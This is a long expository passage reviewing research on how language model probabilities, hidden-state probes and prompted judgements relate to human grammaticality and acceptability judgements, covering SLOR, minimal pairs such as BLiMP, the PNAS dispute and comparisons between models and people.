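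Chomsky was wrong about these two sentences. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) reports that even a trigram model gives the reversed version a probability about 38 times lower, a difference of 5 bits. But his broader point that probability and grammaticality differ still holds. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a surprisal of about 49 bits and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 55. The ungrammatical sentence is therefore about 64 times as probable, which Futrell and Mahowald attribute to its more common words.

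*Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) gives another reason why a probability cutoff can't define grammar. If every sentence with a probability above 0.01 counted as grammatical, a language could have at most 100 grammatical sentences, because the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1. A lower cutoff allows more sentences, but still only a finite number.

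### What people judge

Grammaticality is whether a sentence obeys the rules of the language, and acceptability is how natural it sounds to a speaker. Researchers can measure only acceptability, which also depends on how plausible a sentence is and how hard it is to process. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English, but most people struggle to understand it. People can also overlook the error in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb. According to *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022), judgements may also depend on how much ungrammatical language a person has encountered, and in several languages they may be hard to reproduce.

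In a typical experiment, people rate sentences on a scale or choose the better of two. Some people give higher ratings than others, so researchers often rescale each person's ratings to the same average and spread. Researchers can also calculate ratings from choices. Sprouse and colleagues had people compare all 120 orders of the words in Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", two at a time, and calculated ratings with the method used for chess players. Three orders were rated higher than the original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

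To get sentences ranging in quality from perfect to terrible, Lau and colleagues used Google Translate to turn English sentences from the British National Corpus into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back. One original sentence, which ended with "their firepower was deadly", had an average acceptability rating of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4. After translation through Japanese, the ending became "firepower they were fatal", and the sentence's average rating was 1.18.

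Online participants then rated how natural the 2,500 sentences sounded. The response format (two options, four options or a slider) made little difference, since the average ratings from any two formats had a correlation of at least 0.92. Sentence length also had little effect, with correlations of about −0.1.

Participants often used the middle of the slider when rating sentences, as they did when rating how fat or thin a pictured person was. They rarely did so when rating how odd or even a number was. Acceptability therefore seems to come in degrees even within one person's judgements. Lau and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that grammaticality also comes in degrees. A strict set of rules could produce the same ratings if sentences also varied in plausibility and difficulty.

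### Correcting for length and word frequency

If length has little effect on acceptability but a large effect on probability, a model's score should correct for it. The same goes for word frequency. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Pauls and Klein introduced in 2012 for another task, makes both corrections:

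SLOR = [log P(sentence) − log P(words)] ÷ number of words

P(sentence) comes from the language model. P(words) is the product of the words' overall frequencies, ignoring their order. In these invented examples, all log-probabilities are in bits:

| Sentence | Words | log P(sentence) | log P(words) | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | 4 | −20 | −36 | 4 |
| I saw a yak | 4 | −26 | −42 | 4 |
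| The yak that I saw yesterday was asleep | 8 | −48 | −80 | 4 |
| Saw cat a I | 4 | −32 | −36 | 1 |

The scrambled sentence has a higher raw probability than the longest grammatical one, but SLOR gives all three grammatical sentences the same score and the scrambled one a much lower score. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that SLOR is the average PMI between each word and the words before it.

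Lau and colleagues tested SLOR with several types of model, each trained on about 100 million words. The table shows how well scores from the best model, a recurrent neural network, correlated with average human ratings. The last column gives a realistic upper limit for the models, which is the correlation between one randomly chosen person's rating of each sentence and the average of the other people's ratings.

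| Sentences | Raw log-probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The corrections helped in all four languages, and in Russian the model came close to the human figure. Lau and colleagues argue from this that people's knowledge of grammar could be probabilistic.

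The method worked less well on 133 examples from a syntax textbook by David Adger. The same kind of network, trained on the British National Corpus, reached a correlation of 0.32 with raw log-probability and only 0.23 with SLOR. A bigram model reached 0.45 when it scored each sentence by its least predictable word, after correcting for frequency. These examples are short and often contain a single local error, so one unlikely word may be enough to reveal it. SLOR also performed poorly with the models in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019).

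Sprouse and colleagues objected that errors from machine translation are not the ones that theories of grammar try to explain. They tested SLOR on 230 sentence types from Adger's textbook and 300 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. With trigram and recurrent models, SLOR's correlations with human ratings were 0.52 to 0.55 for the textbook and 0.36 to 0.39 for the journal. They then split the SLOR scores into two categories at whichever point gave the best correlation, and compared the result with the linguists' labels of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". The labels correlated with the ratings at 0.87 for the textbook and 0.78 for the journal, while the split SLOR scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.54.

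The comparison favours the labels because linguists assigned them by judging the same kinds of sentences. Nobody has written a single grammar that produces all the journal's labels. The comparison still shows that these models missed much of what people noticed, but the models are very weak by current standards, so the result doesn't set a limit on what probability can predict.

Another problem with SLOR is that its corrections are the same size for every model. Suppose an earlier passage about Himalayan farming makes "yak" as predictable as "cat" in the invented example. The two sentences now have the same probability, but SLOR still makes a larger correction for the rarer word, so the yak sentence scores 5.5 and the cat sentence 4. *What Goes into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the sizes of the length and frequency corrections to human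 judgements. The corrections can then differ between models, but the score needs human ratings as well as text.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers can compare sentences that hardly differ in length or word frequency instead of correcting for both. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Both verbs follow the same words, so the plausibility of the context can't explain a difference between them. One verb may be more common than the other, so careful experiments also include a singular subject, which requires "is".

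BLiMP (Warstadt et al., 2020) is a collection of minimal pairs divided into 67 sets, each testing one kind of grammatical contrast, such as subject-verb agreement. Guessing would pick the acceptable sentence in 50% of pairs. The sentences come from templates, so some are implausible.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the far larger Llama-3-70B were about 80% accurate on English pairs from BLiMP and similar tests, slightly below Kauf and Ivanova's BLiMP results for BERT and RoBERTa. Scores in other languages vary more. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which scored 75% to 86% on a Dutch version of BLiMP but only 59% to 65% on SLING, a Chinese test.

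A model can sometimes score well without learning much grammar. Futrell and Mahowald note that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on some parts of BLiMP, though not as well as a neural model, because BLiMP doesn't control for how common short word sequences are. In the cabinet example, an n-gram model would need sequences of at least five words to connect "keys" to "are", and an experimenter can put more words between them so that longer sequences also fail to connect them.

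### Messages and errors

For years, researchers gave only brief, informal reasons for using minimal pairs. Hu and colleagues derive the method from a simple account of how sentences come to be written. A writer has a message in mind and usually expresses it grammatically, but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string is then a sum over every message that could have led to it, with or without an error:

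P(string) = Σ P(string | message, g) × P(g | message) × P(message)

Here g is 1 if the writer follows the rules and 0 if not, and the sum covers both values of g for every message. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. To make this assumption hold, they count the choice of construction as part of the message, so "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" express different messages.

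Let ε be the small probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make at each step. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A grammatical sentence nearly always comes from its own message. It could also come from an error in expressing another message, but errors are rare, so its probability is roughly P(message).
2. An ungrammatical sentence can only come from an error. The likeliest source is a message whose grammatical wording is one error away, so its probability is roughly P(message) × ε ÷ K. Each further error would multiply this by ε ÷ K again.
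3. If both sentences in a pair come from the same message, P(message) cancels when we compare them. The grammatical one is more probable by a factor of K ÷ ε, however strange the message is.

For example, suppose that ε is 1/100 and K is 10. An error then makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, which adds about 10 bits of surprisal. With one common message and one rare one, the surprisals in bits would be:

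| Message | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 30 |
| Rare | 40 | 50 |

The grammatical sentence has 10 bits less surprisal than the ungrammatical one in both pairs. But the ungrammatical version of the common message also has less surprisal than the grammatical version of the rare one, because the difference between the messages is larger than the 10 bits added by an error.

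Hu and colleagues show the same effect in GPT-2 with eight strings, made by combining "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. On average, these three have lower surprisal than the other five. But GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than several.

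These two strings differ by a single letter, so sentences that look similar can still have different messages. The problem is worse in a pair such as "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model that had learned the rule about "herself" could still give the second sentence a higher probability, just because "he" is a much more common subject than "Cordelia".

The account makes the simplifying assumption that the chance of an error is roughly the same for every message, although Hu and colleagues admit that a message that needs several nested clauses might lead to more errors. It also assumes that no far more probable message could produce the tested sentence through a single error.

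### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two models for each language. They predicted that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would correlate across pairs, because both depend on the message. The correlation was strongly positive in both languages and generally weaker for pairs with less similar meanings, as measured by a separate model that represents sentences as vectors. This is fairly weak evidence for the account, since two sentences that share most of their words would have similar probabilities under almost any theory.

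If plausibility affects people's ratings of both sentences in a pair equally, it should cancel out of the difference between those ratings, just as it cancels out of the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities. The two differences should therefore be correlated, and more strongly when the sentences are closer in meaning. Both predictions held for English pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry*. In Chinese, the differences were correlated, but the correlation did not clearly weaken as the sentences differed more in meaning. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs before filtering, compared with 1,883 in English, and its pairs varied less in how similar their meanings were. Hu and colleagues also suggest that their Chinese vectors may have measured meaning less well, or that Chinese speakers' judgements may reflect slightly different factors.

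The last prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not in matched pairs. The measure is again AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. In the table of common and rare messages, the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75, although accuracy on matched pairs is 100%.

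Hu and colleagues tried five scores on real data, including raw log-probability, average log-probability per token and SLOR. AUC never exceeded 0.75 for either English model. The average and SLOR did best, but the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences still overlapped heavily. The account can explain this overlap but does not by itself predict how large it should be, because it allows anything from almost no separation to nearly perfect separation, depending on how much the messages vary in probability.

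### Should there be a single threshold?

Critics see the poor separation as a failure of the models. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to them. His example comes from asking ChatGPT which of two words should come next, not from measuring their probabilities. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) object more specifically that people can judge a sentence by itself, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison differs from them. They argue that if probability reveals grammatical knowledge, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

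Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should exist even for a model with perfect knowledge of grammar. In the table of common and rare messages, any threshold that accepts the grammatical sentence at 40 bits must also accept the ungrammatical one at 30. Length causes the same problem for raw probability. A language model gives every string a probability above zero, and grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so infinitely many of them must be less probable than any given ungrammatical string.

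The reply is a good defence of minimal pairs, because the lack of a threshold doesn't show that a model lacks grammar. People's ratings don't have a clean threshold either, since Lau and colleagues found that people rated many of Adger's grammatical sentences below some of his ungrammatical ones. But the high correlations between linguists' labels and people's ratings suggest that people separate single sentences much better than the models' probabilities do. The reply also doesn't settle whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without a comparison sentence, and any evidence that it does would have to come from something other than its probabilities.

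### Looking inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for this evidence in models' hidden states, the vectors a model computes before it produces probabilities. Both trained a probe, a simple classifier that labels a sentence grammatical or ungrammatical from its vector.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by adding random words, deleting words or shuffling a stretch of five tokens. They then trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using the vector at each sentence's last token. The probe beat average log-probability per token on BLiMP and two other English tests, although their errors were quite different from those in the damaged copies. It did worse than log-probability on pairs where both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible, as we would expect if it had mostly learned about grammar.

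The probe also worked in languages it had not trained on. The gains were largest for Gemma-2-9B, with these AUCs:

| Language | Log-probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Log-probability still did better on the Dutch minimal pairs, scoring 86% to the probe's 84%. The two measures were only weakly to moderately related in English, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47 across models and tests.

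Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its vector falls on the grammatical side of a boundary along this direction. The boundary is fixed in advance, so the probe judges single sentences with one threshold, as Leivada and colleagues demand.

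A probe trained on linguists' examples detected grammaticality in 94% of BLiMP's 67 sets for Qwen3-14B, but in only 13% for the smallest Pythia model. A set counted as detected if the probe did at least 5 percentage points better on it than a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Li and Kim also checked whether the probe was just measuring probability. They trained it on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth, so a probe that relied on probability would have learned to give the wrong answers. Accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some it rose. In another test, they trained the probe on plausible sentences and tested it on implausible ones, and its accuracy fell by about 1 point on average.

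These results are good evidence that the models' hidden states carry information about grammar that is partly separate from probability, but they don't show that the models can judge sentences as well as people. With its fixed threshold, Li and Kim's probe was generally less accurate than comparing probabilities within minimal pairs. Even in the five models with the strongest results, its accuracy on English averaged only about 67% in the cases counted as successes. A more complex probe, or one that used other layers, might do better.

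A probe also can't show whether a model uses the information to predict the next word. Li and Kim found that, in nearly all the models, some kinds of error were easier to detect with the probe and others with probability. They suggest that some grammatical information in the hidden states doesn't affect the output probabilities, in which case minimal pairs would underestimate what a model has learned.

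## Measured probabilities compared with prompted judgements

Linguists mostly find out what speakers know about grammar by asking them. A language model can answer the same questions, but its answers often conflict with the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

A researcher can test whether a language model favors "Every child has studied" over "Every child have studied" in two ways. The first is to compute the log-probability of each sentence and check whether the grammatical one scores higher. The second is to ask the model "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", list the two sentences as 1 and 2, and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. This second method is a form of label scoring, so it also uses log-probabilities, but of the answer labels rather than the sentences.

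To cancel out any preference for one label, researchers usually ask twice, with the order reversed, and average:

preference = ½ × [(log P("1") − log P("2"), grammatical sentence first) + (log P("2") − log P("1"), grammatical sentence second)]

Suppose the log probability of the answer "1" exceeds that of "2" by 2 nats when the grammatical sentence comes first and by 1 nat when it comes second. The preference for the grammatical sentence is then ½ × (2 − 1), or 0.5 nats. Averaging over the two orders removes the model's 1.5-nat bias toward the label "1".

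### Early models did worse when prompted

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares measured probabilities with prompted judgements on four tasks. It uses three sizes of Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, all long out of date.

| Task | Example | Direct measurement | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
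| Predict the last word | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings | Probability of "wings" | Ask which word comes next, then measure "wings" |
| Choose between two words | The archer released the arrow / interview | Compare the two words | Ask which word is likelier, then compare them |
| Judge one sentence | Every child has studied | Compare the sentence with its ungrammatical partner | Ask if it is a good sentence, then compare "Yes" and "No" |
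| Compare two sentences | Every child has / have studied | Compare the two sentences | Ask which is better, then compare "1" and "2" |

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word. Prompts worked better when the model saw both sentences than when it judged one at a time, at least for models that did better than chance. In the one-sentence task, however, the direct score was still based on comparing two sentences, so part of its advantage over prompting comes from the design.

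The one clear exception was a small test on Mandarin sentence pairs, in which a GPT-3.5 model scored about 60% with direct measurement and 80% with prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that the model was poorly suited to scoring Chinese sentences with no context, and that the Chinese text in the prompt helped.

They proposed treating the difference as one between competence and performance, the distinction linguists make between what speakers know and how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. On this view, a model's string probabilities reflect its competence and its answers to prompts reflect its performance, so a wrong answer would not prove that the model had failed to learn the rule.

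Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took a related idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Similarly, a prompt requires a model not only to know the grammar but also to interpret a question and answer in the right format. If these extra demands matter, they should lower weaker models' scores the most.

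To test this, they measured the "demand gap", the advantage of the easier method over the harder one, in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they calculated the gap as a difference in log odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If a small model scored 80% with direct measurement and 50% with prompts, its gap would be ln 4 − ln 1, or 1.39. A larger model that scored 90% and 85% would have a gap of 0.46.

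The gap between measured probabilities and prompted judgements shrank with model size for both word prediction and grammar, though the grammar result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The gap hardly changed in the Pythia and OLMo families, whose prompted answers about grammar stayed close to chance at every size tested. In one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, direct word prediction levelled off early in training, while prompted word prediction kept improving. This supports the account, but base models are hard to test by prompting.

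### Plausible sentences and fragile prompts

The same problem arises with meaning. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. In the hardest pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", both sentences describe possible events but one is less likely. The models gave the sentence describing the likelier event a higher probability in 71% to 82% of these pairs, while people's average ratings favoured it in 95%.

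Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the prompts. Mistral's results depended heavily on the wording:

| Method | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Say whether one sentence is plausible, after a definition | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
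| Say whether one sentence is plausible, no definition | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The instruction-tuned model scored higher with the best prompt than by direct measurement, but testing it with only one of the other prompts would have greatly underestimated its ability. Instruction tuning also lowered Mistral's direct score on these pairs. On the easier pairs, tuning made little difference, and all three models had direct scores between 91% and 97%.

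Direct measurement also requires choices, such as whether to score a single word or the whole sentence. Kauf and colleagues used sentences like "The girl had a little beak", which makes sense after a sentence about a girl dressing up as a canary but not after one about a cute child. The word "beak" was more probable after the helpful context in 90% to 99% of items, depending on the model, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84%. After an unexpected word, the models quickly adjusted their predictions, and the words that followed were sometimes more probable in the odd context than in the helpful one.

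### Eighty sentences in PNAS

These differences led to a dispute in the journal *PNAS*. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight kinds of construction, such as adjective order and nested clauses, and half were ungrammatical. Each model judged each sentence ten times, giving 2,400 answers.

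Overall accuracy was close to chance, and the models mostly answered "yes". Because half the sentences were grammatical, we can work out from these two figures how often each model was right about each kind:

| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" answers | Right on grammatical sentences | Right on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
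| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

The models also changed their answers between repetitions about a fifth of the time. Some of these changes may come from random sampling, since the models ran on their default settings. But inconsistency didn't cause the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%.

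Dentella and colleagues gave the same sentences to 80 native speakers, ten for each construction. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. They also became more accurate and consistent as sentences were repeated, which the models generally did not. The researchers concluded that there was no good reason to adopt such models as theories of human language at that stage.

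Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the test had measured the models' understanding of the question as well as their knowledge of grammar. They wrote a matching sentence for each test sentence to form a minimal pair, then compared the probabilities that the two GPT-3 models gave to the sentences in each pair. Both models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except those with nested clauses, where people's judgements were 47.1% accurate.

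They also subtracted the surprisal of each sentence's partner from the sentence's own surprisal, and compared the difference with the share of people who had accepted the sentence. The correlations were −0.74 and −0.67, so people more often accepted sentences that were less surprising than their partners. This links the probabilities to human judgements, but it is weaker evidence of fine-grained agreement than it looks. People accepted most grammatical sentences and rejected many ungrammatical ones, so a score that only identified the grammatical sentence in each pair would also correlate strongly with their judgements.

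Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the original labels. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. They then prompted four models with the instructions given to the human participants, which were to answer C if the sentence was correct and N if it wasn't. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people.

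In *Reply to Hu et al*, the original researchers (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that people had judged single sentences while the models had the benefit of a comparison. They looked for a single surprisal threshold that would separate all the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, but the best threshold was only 60% accurate for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024), they extended this test to the 13 models that Hu and Frank had used, and accuracy ranged from 55% to 61%.

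The threshold figures are weak evidence of whether the models had learned the grammar, since a model with perfect grammatical knowledge could still fail this test. The complaint about human data is stronger, because Hu and colleagues called the models' abilities human-like without asking people to choose between the sentences in the same pairs, which would have been an easy experiment to run.

Leivada and colleagues also argued that judging grammar isn't demanding, because people find it very easy. That doesn't answer Hu and Frank, whose claim was about what the task demands of a model. A further objection was that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 might have seen the test sentences, which were already online. This is possible, but neither side tested it.

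Lastly, Leivada and colleagues objected to how Hu and colleagues had coded the replies, such as counting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a "C". With such replies marked wrong, people were more accurate than the two GPT-3 models, but Leivada and colleagues accepted that the newer models did better.

The original study therefore showed that three early models answered one question poorly, but not that they lacked the grammatical knowledge to answer it well. The minimal pairs are good evidence that the two GPT-3 models had much of that knowledge, though not that they used it as people do.

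### Large models catch up, without introspection

Prompting became more accurate as models grew. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs from BLiMP and *Linguistic Inquiry*. Measured probabilities were more accurate than prompting in models below 70 billion parameters, but prompting was slightly more accurate from 70 billion upwards.

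The two methods still often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 between them, where 0 means that two methods agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means that they always agree. If both methods were right on 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs (both right on 72.25% and both wrong on 2.25%). At the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 would raise agreement only to about 81%.

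Song and colleagues use the term "introspection" for a model drawing on its own string probabilities when it answers a prompt. Whether models do this is hard to test, because two good models will agree about most sentences even if neither has any access to its own probabilities. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model with close relatives, including versions of OLMo that differed only in the random order of their training data.

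If a model can introspect, its prompted answers should predict its own string probabilities better than they predict the string probabilities of a very similar model. For example, if model A's answers correlate at 0.20 with A's probabilities and also at 0.20 with the similar model's, the answers contain no information specific to A. The test used 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right can't reveal such a difference.

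Models' prompted answers were not especially good predictors of their own string probabilities, even though one of the eight prompts asked, "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" The average correlations between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. They were higher for more similar models, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than this similarity would lead us to expect.

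A second experiment asked models to choose the better of two next words, a task closer to what they learn in training. It included meaningless sentences and random strings of words, so that a shared right answer couldn't make all the models agree. It also found no evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove introspection is absent, and that larger or closed models might behave differently. Earlier studies that reported signs of introspection had first trained the models further, in one case to predict their own outputs.

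### Where prompting wins clearly

Prompts have shown a much larger advantage in tests of sentence stress. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) used sentences whose meaning depends on which word the speaker stresses. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend and nothing to anyone else. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, because a book is all the teacher got, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because her friend got one too.

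The test had 282 such pairs, each with a context that made one sentence better. One context is the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", and the answer should stress "senator" in "Phil gave a book to the senator". Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He compared the probabilities of the two sentences as replies, asked the models to choose between them, and asked for a "yes" or "no" about each one.

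String probabilities were more accurate than chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller models they were also more accurate than prompts asking for a choice or a yes-or-no answer. But when asked to choose, Gemma 4 31B was right on 95.3% of items with one wording of the prompt and 91.7% with the other, both well above its score from string probabilities. Choice prompts were significantly more accurate than string probabilities in five of the 34 combinations of model and wording, four of them with Gemma 4 models. Yes-or-no prompts were generally less accurate than choice prompts, especially in larger models.

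Pasternak suggests that models seldom use bold text or capitals for stress when nothing earlier in the conversation has used them. Two sentences that mark stress this way are then both unlikely replies, so comparing their probabilities is a noisy test. Prompting the model to choose between them avoids this problem because the marked words are already in the input. It also shows the model both sentences together, which makes it clearer what the question is about.

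If this is right, stranger markings should lower the accuracy of string probabilities more than that of choices. The second experiment replaced the usual markings with random symbols on either side of the stressed word, as in "Lucy only @:#swam#:@ yesterday". Accuracy generally fell, but string probabilities still beat chance in every model, so the models had learned something about stress that didn't depend on familiar formatting. Choices lost less accuracy than string probabilities, even after adjusting for each method's starting accuracy, and they now beat string probabilities in 12 cases instead of five. Yes-or-no answers fell to about chance.

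The prediction held, but the experiment doesn't separate the two proposed advantages of choosing. Seeing the same odd symbols around two different words may help a model work out what they are for, even if it is unlikely to write them itself. The poor yes-or-no results suggest that the comparison matters more, although Pasternak notes that better prompts might improve those results. The rarity of the symbols is only a partial explanation, because both sentences in a pair contain them. They change the ranking only if they are more unexpected around one word than around the other.

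Hu and Levy's Mandarin result may be an early case of the same effect, because that model was also scoring text it was poorly prepared to produce.

### One kind of knowledge or two?

If prompted answers don't come from a model's string probabilities, they might come from facts about grammar that the model learned from textbooks and online discussions. A model could then answer questions about grammar correctly without being able to follow the rules in its own text, and its string probabilities would be the better measure of its language ability. Hu and Levy propose something close to this, and Song and colleagues also warn against treating prompted answers as a measure of the knowledge that models use to produce text.

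Pasternak's alternative interpretation is that string probabilities test something like production and prompts test something like comprehension. A model may use different knowledge to interpret input than to generate output, in which case neither method would be the true measure of the model's knowledge.

The comparison with human production and comprehension is useful but inexact. A model computes the probability of a sentence by processing each word as input before predicting the next, so direct measurement also involves some comprehension. Prompting requires more than comprehension, because the model must also apply terms such as "acceptable" or "better" correctly. The evidence that the two methods draw on separate bodies of knowledge is also indirect. They could draw on the same knowledge and still show low agreement if each added its own errors, such as the effect of word frequency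 on string probabilities or of wording on prompted answers.

A better test would require a model to use the meaning of a sentence without asking for a judgement about it. Pasternak suggests code generation as one such task. For example, a researcher could ask for one program that follows "Only delete the OLD files" and another that follows "Only DELETE the old files", then check whether moving the stress changes what the program does.

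## Scoring models and people on the same test

A person who takes a test gives a choice, a rating or a response time, while a language model gives probabilities. To compare the two, a researcher needs a linking function, which is a rule that turns the model's probabilities into a prediction about the human response. For reading times, surprisal theory predicts a fixed number of extra milliseconds for each bit of surprisal. For multiple-choice questions, researchers use several reasonable rules, which can lead to different conclusions.

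Suppose 100 people answer a question with three options, and a model gives each option a small probability as a continuation of the question:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model's probability | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Prediction: always the top option | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction: rescale to add up to 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Prediction: square, then rescale | 60% | 38% | 2% |

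If A is the right answer, the model is more accurate than people under the first rule and less accurate under the second. The third rule matches people's accuracy but makes C too rare.

The researcher could also sample answers from the model. In ten samples from the rescaled probabilities, A would come up five times on average, but in about a third of such runs it would come up at most three times or at least seven. If the model's answers were not restricted to the list, 98% of its samples would fall outside it.

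### Five ways to read off an answer

A test of pragmatics, the parts of meaning that go beyond the literal words, shows how much the rule matters with real models. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare seven models with 374 people. The test covers deceits, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes, replies that break the usual rules of conversation, and whether two sentences form a coherent story. In one item, Nate is leaving the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks if he is going out. The answer options include the intended meaning (he should take the garbage out), the literal one (she wants to know his plans) and two distractors.

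The models received nearly the same instructions as people and the same numbered options. Hu and colleagues compared the probability a model assigned to each number with the share of people who chose that option. Like people, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 mostly favoured the intended meaning. Its errors were mostly literal readings, and it made them more often than people did. It picked the right punchline for a joke only 55% of the time.

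Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, gave the same items to four models and read off the answers in five ways:

| Method | How it finds the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Free generation | The model writes a reply, and the researchers judge whether it matches the right option |
| Full-answer scoring | Compare the probabilities of the options' full texts, with or without corrections for length and general frequency |
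| Label scoring | List all the options and compare the probabilities of their labels |
| Ratings | Ask for a rating of each option from 1 to 5, and average the ratings weighted by their probabilities |
| Embedding similarity | Compare a vector for the question with a vector for each option |

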